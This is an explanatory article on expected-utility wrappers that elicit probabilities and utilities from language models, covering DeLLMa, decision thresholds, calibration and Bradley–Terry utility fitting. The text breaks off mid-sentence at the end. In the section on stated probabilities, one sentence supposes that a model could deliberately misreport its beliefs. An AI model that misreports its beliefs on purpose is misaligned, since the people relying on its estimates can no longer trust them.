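# Hand-coded expected-utility maximization over probabilities and utilities elicited from language models

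## What the model supplies and what the code decides

In hand-coded expected-utility maximization, a language model estimates how likely the relevant facts are and how good each outcome would be. Ordinary code, called the wrapper, collects these estimates, combines them into a score for each action using a fixed formula, and picks the action with the highest score. In the more common approach, direct prompting, someone describes the decision to the model and the model chooses the action.

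*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known wrapper, chooses crops to plant and stocks to buy. The same division of labour could serve a clinic weighing the risk of a complication against the cost of more care, or a bank deciding whether to block a suspicious payment. The formula is much older than language models, but having a model rather than a person supply the numbers is new.

### The parts of a decision

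Suppose a firm is about to send a shipment worth 10,000 and can insure it in full for 600. An *action* is one of the options open to whoever decides, and here there are two: insuring and going uninsured. A *state* is an unknown fact about the world that affects how an action turns out, in this case whether the shipment gets lost. Each action, combined with each state, leads to an outcome, and each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good it is. If utility simply equals money, the firm faces this table:

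| | Shipment lost | Shipment arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Insure | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| Go uninsured | 0 | 10,000 |

The wrapper still needs the probability of a loss. It prompts the model for one, supplying the firm's information about the route, the carrier and the season, and the model returns 0.04. This is an *elicited probability*, the number a model outputs when prompted for a probability, whether or not it matches any internal belief the model may have.

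The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities over the states, each weighted by its probability:

U(a) = Σ p(s) · u(s, a)

Here a is an action, s is a state, p(s) is the probability of that state, u(s, a) is the utility of taking the action in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. The code computes U(a) for every action and returns the action with the highest result. For the shipment:

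- U(insure) = 0.04 × 9,400 + 0.96 × 9,400 = 9,400
- U(go uninsured) = 0.04 × 0 + 0.96 × 10,000 = 9,600

So the code leaves the shipment uninsured. The firm keeps a certain 600 and accepts an expected loss of 400.

The formula uses the same p(s) for every action, which is correct only if the action does not influence the state. If carriers handle insured cargo more carelessly, the wrapper has to elicit two probabilities of loss, one with insurance and one without.

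Going uninsured is worth 10,000 × (1 − p), and insuring is worth 9,400 whatever happens. The two are equal when the probability p is 0.06. The firm should insure only if p is above this *decision threshold*.

Every choice between two actions that turns on a single yes-or-no event has such a threshold, and Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the general form. Let c_FP be the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of failing to act when the event occurs (a false negative). Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of p · c_FN. Setting the two equal gives

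p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Subtracting each payoff in a table from the best one available in the same state gives the two costs. If the shipment arrives, insuring leaves the firm with 9,400 instead of 10,000, so c_FP is 600. If the shipment is lost, going uninsured leaves it with 0 instead of 9,400, so c_FN is 9,400. The threshold is 600 / 10,000, or 0.06, as before. Entering the full 10,000 as the cost of failing to insure would count the premium twice and wrongly put the threshold at about 0.057.

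Treating utility as money is reasonable for a large firm that sends many shipments. For a small trader whom the loss would bankrupt, the outcome "lost and uninsured" might have a utility of −20,000 instead of 0. Then c_FN rises to 29,400, the threshold drops to 0.02, and the trader should insure at the same elicited probability of 0.04. Both tables rank the outcomes in the same order, so a ranking alone cannot determine the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives a similar example, with a 0.6 chance of rain. Under one set of utilities, taking an umbrella has the higher expected utility (5 against 4), but under another with the same ranking, leaving it at home does (4.4 against 4). Utilities therefore need a scale on which differences have meaning, though its unit and zero point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature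 in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Probabilities can be judged by their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% probability, about 30% of them happen. Checking calibration requires a record of many forecasts and their outcomes, so one shipment is not enough.

### Why expected utility is the standard

The best-known argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 considered a person choosing among lotteries with known probabilities. They set out conditions on that person's preferences, in modern versions usually four:

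- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: for any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it.

They proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities aren't given. He inferred them from preferences too. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows considers rain more likely.

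These theorems support the formula but barely constrain its inputs. Savage's probabilities are one person's degrees of belief, so a shipper could satisfy every axiom and still be badly wrong about how often cargo goes missing.

An older argument, closer to what a firm would want from a wrapper, is that over many similar and independent decisions, the average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected utility. That is a good reason to use the rule on thousands of shipments, but only if the probabilities in the formula are the real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists further objections, including that people make many important decisions only once or a few times.

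Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The main challenges to it involve infinite value, goods that can't be compared, risk aversion, and probabilities too vague for a single number. Vague probabilities probably matter most for wrappers, because a model will usually give one number when asked, even if the evidence supports only a range.

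### Leaving the arithmetic to the model

A model can do this simple arithmetic in its reply, but with direct prompting it may not. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives two sample outputs that show the difference. In both, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 8, declining scores 0, and the model's confidence is 0.95. In one output the model computes 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, sees that this is more than 0, and answers. In the other it declines after remarking that the penalty is large. By the threshold formula, the model should answer when its confidence is above 8/9, or about 0.89, so declining is the wrong decision.

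How often a model's decision contradicts its own stated probability depends heavily on the model. Yamin and colleagues tested six small open models on 200 cases from 20 datasets, varying the costs and using eight wordings, one of which offers insurance against the event. Each model reported a probability and a decision in the same reply. Under direct prompting, between a quarter and a half of every model's decisions contradicted the probability reported with them. The reported probabilities also changed when the prompt included payoffs, by far more than random variation would explain. A wrapper can avoid this shift by asking for the probability in a separate conversation that mentions no payoffs.

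A middle option is to keep everything in the prompt and tell the model to calculate the expected values step by step. With that instruction, three of the larger models in the same tests contradicted themselves in 5 to 8% of decisions, while the others still did so in 15 to 50%. Liu and colleagues used a looser version as a baseline, prompting the model first for the unknown factors, then for their likelihood, and then for a decision. Their wrapper is similar until the last step, where it computes the expected utilities in code instead of having the model choose.

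The strongest models make fewer such mistakes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models the same decisions in three equivalent forms: as a probability threshold, as the costs of the two errors, and as a bet. The weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording and were often higher when the action was a bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the nine, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, and the wording had little effect on it. Doing the multiplication in code is therefore no longer much of a reason to build a wrapper around a leading model. It is still a reason with the small models that organisations run when data cannot leave the premises or each call has to be cheap.

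The code can either advise the model or carry out the decision itself. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) had a program advise a coding agent, a model that edits software on its own, on when to stop working. The agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions. A wrapper that carries out the action itself does not need the model to comply.

### What the code guarantees

Once the model has supplied the probabilities and utilities, the choice follows from them. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) makes this its central design principle. A deterministic rule picks the action from uncertain estimates, so the same estimates always produce the same action. The estimates themselves can still vary. If the model gives a probability of 0.04 on Monday and 0.07 on Tuesday for the same shipment, the wrapper will correctly apply the rule to each estimate, leaving the shipment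 uninsured on Monday and insuring it on Tuesday.

The second guarantee is that anyone can inspect the inputs, which Liu and colleagues call human auditability. A manager who disagrees with the decision on the shipment can find the number they dispute (the 0.04, the 600 or the 10,000), change it and run the code again.

Sun gives an example of how this helps with repairs. A system for scheduling meetings had to decide whether to book a meeting or ask for missing details, and with one model it succeeded in only 75% of the cases where a single detail was missing. In the main failures, the logged estimate was right (the duration was missing) and so was the logged decision (ask). The fault was in a third component, which wrote the question and asked about details the system already had. Restricting that component to the missing details raised success to 100% without changing the estimate or the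 decision rule. If the model had done all three steps in one reply, the fault would have been much harder to find.

Code also returns an error when a number is missing. By contrast, the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested under direct prompting correctly identified which cost was missing, or that none was, in only 11 to 43% of cases. The code's safeguard is lost if the wrapper prompts the model to supply the missing number, since the code cannot distinguish a considered figure from an invented one.

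The code does not guarantee that the inputs are right. Vatsa and Eiers prove that the plan their solver computes is the best one for the estimates it receives, but they note that the proof does not cover how well those estimates match the world. If the real chance of losing the shipment is 0.10, a wrapper that uses 0.04 leaves it uninsured. Every line of the log looks correct, so inspecting it helps only if someone has reason to doubt the 0.04.

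In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) think it is worth building a separate layer that maximizes expected utility, at least for systems that coordinate several models and tools. The language model would make the predictions and the layer would make the decisions. They also present the opposing view, that good prompting may be enough, and concede that there is little evidence that prompted systems perform worse without such a layer. They say prompting works well where stakes are low and errors are easy to correct, and they expect the case for explicit calculation to grow stronger as the stakes and the number of steps increase. This is a forecast, and evidence and analysis still have to settle whether systems with such a layer decide better than the same models choosing for themselves, and whether the expected-utility rule can be trusted when its inputs are miscalibrated.

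## Defining the states and eliciting their probabilities

The decision about the shipment depended on one unknown fact with two possible values. Most decisions depend on several unknown facts, and someone has to choose which ones to include before assigning probabilities to their values. DeLLMa has the language model do both.

### Listing the factors and rating their values

The user supplies a goal, a list of actions and some background text. In the farming example of Liu and colleagues, a farmer in California wants to maximize profit on ten acres, and the background is a summary of a US Department of Agriculture report with current prices and yields. The model lists the factors that could affect the result and gives each a few plausible values. For a choice between apples and avocados, it lists six factors with three values each: the climate, supply chain disruptions, and the change in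 price and in yield of each fruit.

A state consists of one value for every factor, so six factors with three values each produce 3⁶ = 729 states. With all seven fruits in the study, there are 16 factors and about 43 million states. The model rates each value of each factor separately instead of rating whole states, so 16 factors take 48 ratings. Each rating is one of six labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The code looks up a weight for each label and divides it by the sum of the weights for that factor, so that the probabilities for each factor add up to 1.

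Here are the ratings for the climate in one of the sample outputs. The paper does not list the weights behind the labels, so the weights shown are only illustrative.

| Value | Rating | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued drought | very likely | 0.8 | 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62 |
| Mild improvement | somewhat likely | 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.3 = 0.31 |
| Significant improvement | unlikely | 0.1 | 0.1 / 1.3 = 0.08 |

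Because of the division, the probability a label produces depends on the labels given to the other values. "Very likely" becomes 0.62 here, but it would become 0.80 if the model had rated both other values "unlikely". If the model rated all three values "unlikely", each would get 1/3, the same as if it had rated them all "very likely".

### Correlated factors

To get the probability of a whole state, the code multiplies the probabilities of its values:

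p(s) = p₁(v₁) × p₂(v₂) × … × pₖ(vₖ)

Here v₁ is the value of the first factor in that state, p₁(v₁) is its probability, and k is the number of factors. The multiplication is correct only if the factors are independent, which Liu and colleagues assume to keep the computation simple.

Suppose a manufacturer is waiting for two deliveries, each with a probability of 0.1 of arriving late. It can cope with one late delivery, but if both are late, production stops at a cost of 50,000. A backup stock that prevents this costs 1,500. If the code assumes the delays are independent, it calculates a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 that both are late and an expected loss of 500, so it rejects the backup stock. But both deliveries cross the same sea, and a storm that delays one will probably delay the other. If the second is late in 60% of the cases where the first is, the probability that both are late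 is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the expected loss is 3,000. The manufacturer should then buy the stock, so the independence assumption led to the wrong decision even though both of the probabilities the code received were right.

Assuming that factors are independent does no harm when their effects add up. If each late delivery added 5,000 to the cost, however many others were late, the expected cost would be 1,000 whether or not the delays were correlated. The assumption can mislead when factors interact, as price and yield do on a farm, where revenue is price times yield and a poor harvest tends to raise prices. Suppose price and yield can each be 1 or 2 with equal probability. If they are independent, expected revenue is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the price is high exactly when the yield is low, revenue is always 2, and another crop with a certain revenue of 2.1 would be the better choice.

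A wrapper can avoid the assumption by asking for conditional probabilities. It first asks for the chance of a storm, then for the chance of each delay with a storm and without one. This takes more questions, and models may answer them less well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether models' conditional and unconditional estimates were consistent. The probability that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities for each subgroup, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to it. For the language models they tested, the two figures typically differed by much more than they did for a conventional statistical model. Code can run the same check and flag inconsistent estimates.

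### Missing states

DeLLMa prompts the language model for the three most likely values of each factor, and the code then makes their probabilities add up to 1. Any value not on the list therefore has a probability of 0.

For the shipment, a model might list "on time", "a few days late" and "several weeks late". If delays cost the firm nothing, going uninsured is worth 10,000 in all three cases and insuring is worth 9,400, so the code will never insure, even if half of all shipments get lost. A list of the most likely values tends to omit the rare, expensive events that people buy insurance against. One remedy is to add "something else" to every factor and elicit a probability for it. That value also needs a utility for each action. Since nobody knows what it stands for, a cautious builder might use the utility of the worst plausible outcome.

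The model can also leave out a whole factor. This does not matter if the factor changes the utility of every action by the same amount, as a flat tax on the farm would. Leaving out a ban on avocado imports can matter because the ban favours one crop, but it may do little harm, since a well-informed rating of the avocado price already reflects the chance of a ban. When Liu and colleagues removed one factor at random, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model.

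### Ways to ask for a probability

Verbal labels are coarse. For a factor with two values, such as "lost" and "arrives", six labels allow at most 36 pairs of ratings, and the table of weights determines the probability each pair produces. With the weights above, rating "lost" as "unlikely" and "arrives" as "very likely" gives a probability of loss of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11. This is above the firm's threshold of 0.06, so the code would insure. A slightly different table would reverse the decision even if the model's ratings stayed the same. Labels are better suited to decisions where a difference of ten percentage points is unimportant.

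Asking for a *stated number*, such as the 0.04 for the shipment, makes the table unnecessary, but the numbers can also be coarse. When the small models tested by Yamin and colleagues gave short answers, their probabilities came from a limited set of values, and two answers to the same prompt were identical about half the time. Rounding matters little around 0.5, but between 0.05 and 0.10 it can change whether the firm insures.

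The wrapper can also read *token probabilities*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every candidate. If the question is whether the shipment will be lost, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.05 and "No" 0.85, the wrapper divides 0.05 by their sum, 0.90, to get 0.056. This takes a single call and produces finely graded numbers. But not every provider reveals token probabilities, and they measure how likely the model is to write "Yes", which also depends on the wording and on the style of answer it learned in training. They are even harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers, because it may already have reached "No" in its reasoning.

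A fourth option is to elicit a number several times and take the average. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, and sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. At an even split, the average of five numbers sampled after the same reasoning has 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 times the variance of a single number. The average of five numbers each sampled after new reasoning has only 0.2 times the variance, so a wrapper should restart the reasoning for every sample.

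Averaging samples makes it less likely that the same shipment gets a probability of 0.04 on Monday and 0.07 on Tuesday, but it cannot remove an error that all the samples share. Averaging across models also has limits. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of bots from tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, with a team of ten professional forecasters. The ten best bots together scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while all 274 bots together scored 12.08 points below them.

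According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners of these tournaments combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it within a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is useful in an expected-utility calculation because a probability of 0 removes a state, however bad it would be. But the minimum has to be well below the decision threshold, the probability above which the code takes precautions. With a minimum of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001, the code would take precautions every time.

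### Asking before the payoffs appear

The probability of losing a shipment depends on things like the route and the season, while the utilities account for what the loss would cost. If a model gives a higher probability because the loss would bankrupt the trader, the expected-utility calculation counts the severity of the loss twice.

Yamin and colleagues measured how much payoffs affect the probabilities that small models report. They turned individual records from 20 datasets, on subjects such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure, into short descriptions, for example of a student who might drop out. Each model first estimated the probability five times from the description alone, and the average served as the reference. In a new conversation, the model received the same description along with a decision to make and the penalties for a wrong choice, such as 100 for giving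 a student unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support one who then drops out. It reported both a probability and a decision.

The two figures would differ somewhat even if the payoffs had no influence, because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. To find out how much of the difference this explains, the researchers repeated prompts and measured two spreads: σ_C for a probability reported with a decision, and σ_A for one reported without. The reference is an average of five answers, so its variance is σ_A²/5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, random variation alone produces an average absolute difference of

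floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

If D is the average absolute difference that they observed, the part that random variation does not explain is

excess = √(D² − floor²)

or 0 if D is below the floor. If both spreads were 0.05, for example, the floor would be about 0.04, and an observed difference of 0.20 would leave an excess of 0.195.

The excess was between 0.16 and 0.24 under direct prompting, and between 0.10 and 0.27 when the prompt included step-by-step reasoning or a worked example. Shifts of this size are about 1.7 to 4.5 times the firm's threshold of 0.06. Because they are absolute differences, they do not show whether higher stakes made the models more or less pessimistic. As described earlier, the direct decisions often contradicted even these shifted probabilities, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

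DeLLMa only partly separates the two questions. Its forecasting prompt contains no table of payoffs, but it presents the task as choosing the best action and includes the fruits' prices and yields. A stricter wrapper would ask for the probability in a conversation that does not mention a decision.

The same researchers also tried to remove the problem by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on selected examples. The examples paired each model's own reference probability with the action that maximizes expected utility under it. Training on short answers reduced the excess to between 0.02 and 0.12. The shifts were two to three times larger in subject areas that the training had left out, while new ways of describing the payoffs barely affected them. The training's effect on decisions, by contrast, carried over well to new subjects, but when the payoffs came in an entirely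 new form, 16 to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability.

None of this training used real outcomes, so it made the models more consistent without making their estimates more accurate. After training on cases with missing costs, the smallest Gemma model correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 85% of cases, and the other five models did so in at least 93%. This may be more useful to someone building a wrapper than the gain in consistency, because such a model could check a decision for missing costs before the code runs.

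### Whether stated probabilities match the model's choices

A probability elicited on its own may have little connection to how the model makes decisions. If the model uses information in its own choices that its reported probability doesn't reflect, a wrapper that collects only the probability loses that information.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues devised two tests of whether a model's choices are consistent with the probabilities it states. Neither requires knowing the model's utilities. The first test compares cases with the same stated probability. Suppose a model gives two patients a probability of 0.3 but diagnoses the disease in only one of them. If such choices are right more often than chance, the model has used information that the stated probability doesn't reflect. The second test checks whether the model diagnoses the disease more often when its stated probability is higher. If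 a model passes both, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities, though the model could still be misreporting its beliefs on purpose.

The tests covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases each. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model gave its probability and its decision (disease, no disease, or no diagnosis) in separate conversations.

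All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how much information the stated probabilities lacked, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the other models. Heart disease was the worst task, with an average reduction of 16% across the models, and fever was the best, with 2%. Recalibrating the probabilities did not make the models pass. The models did better on the second test. Their choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations, the evidence was compatible with such movement in six, and only Llama's choices on fever clearly violated the requirement.

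Smolin and Wilder tried to predict a model's answers from a single hidden number, which they interpret as its degree of belief. They wrote 16 prompts about the same unknown fact. Three asked for its probability as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range, and 13 asked for decisions. The nine models answered them for up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. They inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

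For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The stated probability alone accounted for more than 90% of the best models' performance above chance, but it was a much poorer summary for weak models. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

The two studies are compatible, because a stated probability can predict most of a model's choices and still omit some of the model's information about the patient. Both found the closest match in stronger models, so a wrapper around a leading model probably loses little by collecting only the stated probability. With a small model, it is worth also recording the model's own decision and checking whether it helps predict the outcome.

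### Calibration on real-world events

A probability that accurately reflects what drives a model's choices can still be wrong about the world. Liu and colleagues checked DeLLMa's forecasts against what happened to each factor. They grouped forecasts with similar probabilities, measured the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and averaged the gaps. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Claude 3.

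The first two figures look good, but the farming forecasts all concern one growing season in California, so a single drought affects many of them. The models did less well on a second measure in the same study, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the value that occurred. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.09 and Claude 1.20. Assigning 1/3 to each of three values without reading the report would score ln 3, or about 1.10.

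Good calibration can therefore go together with almost no information, which is why forecasting studies usually report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). It breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* measures the calibration error, *resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and *uncertainty* depends only on how often the events happen. A forecaster who assigns every question a probability equal to the overall frequency of "yes" has perfect calibration but no resolution.

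*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used this constant forecast as its baseline. Models answered 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and were given no background or search results. On events after the models' training data ended, the baseline scored 0.216. Four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, so their resolution exceeded their calibration error by only 0.024 to 0.033. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.234, which was worse than the baseline. Scores varied more by topic than between the Claude models. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports.

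Giving a model evidence usually improves its probability estimates. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 216 past Polymarket questions and let them search an archive of Reddit posts written before a cutoff date, so that no model could look up the result. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight models, and Qwen3 32B's score fell from 0.234 to 0.179 (lower is better). Searching helped when Reddit users had discussed what later decided the event, and hurt when the archive contained only speculation.

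The best current systems forecast much better. The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate.

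Good Judgment, which sells forecasts made by people, objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the benchmark's supposedly harder questions can be settled from sports or climate databases. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that the forecasters could see the market price on many questions. Most scored worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. Dominus's objection matters for wrappers because no market quotes a price for the loss of a particular firm's shipment.

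A direct comparison from Metaculus supports the institute's conclusion. Wilson reports a gap of 0.26 points between the ten best bots and the professionals, which is far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Still, four of the professionals beat every individual bot. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems.

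These comparisons measure overall accuracy and do not report calibration separately. Some of the systems also correct their probabilities before submitting them. *AI Forecasting in 2026: What 11 Analyses Say* mentions one that beat the human crowd only after such a correction, while the crowd's forecasts were not corrected. A wrapper that asks a model for one number, without a search or a correction, resembles the setup in the Polymarket test more than it resembles the top-ranked systems.

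The system's builder can measure calibration on past cases, as long as the prompt includes only what the firm knew before each shipment left and the model has not learned the result from its training data. Rare events require many cases. Among 50 shipments that the model assigns a 0.04 probability of loss, the firm should expect 2 losses if the estimate is right and 5 if the real rate is 0.10, and chance could easily account for the difference. Among 2,000 such shipments, it should expect 80 or 200 losses, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

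## Eliciting the utilities

A utility depends on what the user wants, so records of past shipments can't show that it was wrong, as they can for a probability of loss. A wrapper has to get its utilities from the user or from a model that estimates them on the user's behalf. DeLLMa prompts a model for rankings instead of numbers and computes the utilities from those rankings.

### Ranking sampled outcomes

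The farm has about 43 million states, too many to score one by one, so Liu and colleagues' code draws a sample. For each sampled state, it picks a value for every factor at random, using the probabilities elicited earlier, so that likely values turn up often. It then pairs each sampled state with each action. One pair might be a year of continued drought, high apple prices and poor avocado yields in which the farmer has planted apples. If the code drew separate states for each fruit, one fruit could look better only because its sample contained fewer droughts.

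In the main experiments, the code draws 64 states and pairs each with every fruit, which makes 448 pairs when there are seven fruits. It shuffles the pairs into batches of 32, and the model ranks each batch by how well the pairs serve the user's goal. Consecutive batches share a quarter of their items in the farming task and half in the stock task. Without shared items, there would be no way to know whether the best item in one batch is better than the worst in another.

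The code then turns each ranking into pairwise comparisons. It can record that every item beats every item below it, which gives 496 comparisons per batch, or only that the top item beats each of the other 31. The second option discards most of the ranking, but it makes sense if the model can identify the best outcome and orders the rest more or less at random. Liu and colleagues suspect this happens with stocks.

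Finally, the code fits a *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. Each item i gets a score u_i, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

Two items with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. An item that scores 1.1 higher than another wins 75% of them, and one that scores 2.2 higher wins 90%. The code looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable, and DeLLMa uses these scores as utilities.

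To check this step, Liu and colleagues themselves marked which outcome in each of a set of pairs better served the goal in the prompt. GPT-4 agreed with them on 70.4% of the pairs, Gemini 1.5 on 69.6% and Claude 3 on 65.3%. Guessing would give 50%, and the annotators agreed with each other on 77.5%. If every pair has one right answer and all mistakes are independent, these figures imply that an annotator was right about 87% of the time and GPT-4 about 77%. But the annotators were the paper's authors, so the result is little evidence of whether a farmer or an investor would agree with the rankings.

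### Order and distance

Agreement on pairs covers only the order of the outcomes, and the order alone does not determine the choice, as the small trader's case showed. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, a user should prefer a middle outcome worth 0.6 to a 50-50 gamble between the best and worst, but should take the gamble if the middle outcome is worth 0.4.

Scores that convey only order form an *ordinal scale*. The kind that expected utility needs, on which differences have meaning, is an *interval scale*.

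Differences between Bradley–Terry scores measure how consistently one item beats another, although the scores look like an interval scale. Any competent model will rank 10,000 above both 9,999 and 0 every time, so these comparisons provide no evidence that one gap is larger. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) raises this objection to the way developers train language models on human comparisons. In its experiments, the Bradley–Terry model poorly predicted the strength of preference that people reported directly.

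*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, offers a partial defence. It found that a Bradley–Terry model can learn a good deal about distances from comparisons alone. This is plausible if judges make more mistakes on close pairs, because the error rate then indicates how close a pair is. But the distances then come from the judge's mistakes, so comparisons made by a model that never makes mistakes provide no information about distance.

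The fit also fails for such a model. If A beats B in all ten comparisons, the formula gives that result a probability of 0.62 when their scores differ by 3 and 0.94 when they differ by 5. The probability keeps rising with the difference, so no finite difference fits best. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the general condition, which dates from 1957. A finite and unique fit exists only if every item can be reached from every other by following arrows from winner to loser. In a perfectly consistent ranking, no arrow leads up from the bottom item, so the condition is not met.

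DeLLMa's comparisons will almost never meet this condition. With the top-item method, about 19 batches produce at most 19 winners, so more than 400 of the 448 pairs never win a comparison. The scores of those pairs would fall without limit.

The usual remedy is *regularization*, a penalty that keeps the scores from drifting too far apart. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, proposes one and reports that its size hardly affects the resulting ranking. Its size does affect the distances between scores, however. Suppose A beats B ten times out of ten, and B beats C six times out of ten. B then scores about 0.4 above C. If the fit subtracts a penalty of 0.1 × d² from the log-likelihood, where d is the distance between A and B, A scores 2.8 above B. With a penalty of d², A scores only 1.2 above B. So B's position between A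 and C depends partly on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the user.

The error would be large for the shipment. Its three possible results are 10,000, 9,400 and 0, and a model will rank them in that order every time. Because the comparisons are symmetrical, a fit that penalizes all scores equally puts the middle result halfway between the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, insuring would then have a utility of 0.5 instead of 0.94, and the code would insure only if the probability of loss were above 0.5, rather than above the correct threshold of 0.06.

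DeLLMa ranks many sampled outcomes instead of three, which changes the scores without solving the problem. If scores rise evenly with rank, the action with the higher average score is the one whose outcomes rank higher in more than half of their comparisons with the other action's outcomes. With a 0.10 probability of loss, going uninsured has the better outcome in about 90% of these comparisons, so the code would choose it, even though its expected utility is 9,000, compared with 9,400 for insuring. The method is least suitable for decisions like this, which depend on a rare, severe loss. It is probably safer for choosing crops, since a fruit that usually earns more than another tends to earn more on average too.

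### Money and other measured units

A wrapper often doesn't need to elicit utilities from a model. The firm can get the value of the shipment and the price of the insurance from its own documents. In the farming task, Liu and colleagues defined the true utility of a fruit as its price times its yield, so a wrapper could elicit estimates of both and multiply them. Amounts in dollars, hours or tonnes already show how far apart outcomes are, and the firm can later check them against what happened.

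Money is an imperfect measure of utility because twice as much money is not always twice as good, for example to a small trader who would be bankrupted by a loss. Some outcomes, such as a shorter commute or a noisier street, also have no price. A wrapper that helps people find a flat has to weigh these against each other, and it could ask a model how much a particular user would pay for each flat.

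In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. They gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for particular flights, flats and hotel rooms. They also presented pairs of items with their prices and asked how far the price of one would have to change before the person no longer cared which to take. If someone would pay at most 2,000 for one flat and 2,300 for another, and both cost 1,900, the price of one should have to change by 300.

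The researchers asked each question 15 times and looked for the values that best fitted all the average answers. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6% of the listed price for flights and flats, depending on the model, and 19 to 45% for hotels. For GPT-5.5, the error was about $15 on a flight, $52 on a month's rent and $106 on a hotel room. Most of the disagreement was between the two kinds of question, and more repetitions would not remove it.

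Errors like these change a decision only when the options are close in utility. In 48 comparisons, the two kinds of question produced clear preferences for opposite items once with GPT-5.5 and six times with Claude Opus 4.8. The study included no human answers, so it doesn't show which kind of question comes closer to what people want, or whether people would be more consistent. A builder should at least use the same kind of question for every option, because otherwise the choice may depend on which option got which question.

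### A formula written by the developer

Where several goals matter at once, the developer can write the utility function and leave the model to estimate its parts. Marom (2026), in *UtilityMax Prompting*, describes how to build one. The developer splits the goal into separate conditions and sorts them into gates and qualities. A *gate* is a condition that rules an option out if it fails, such as a carrier's licence to transport chemicals. A *quality*, such as speed or good tracking, only makes an option better. Gates multiply and qualities add:

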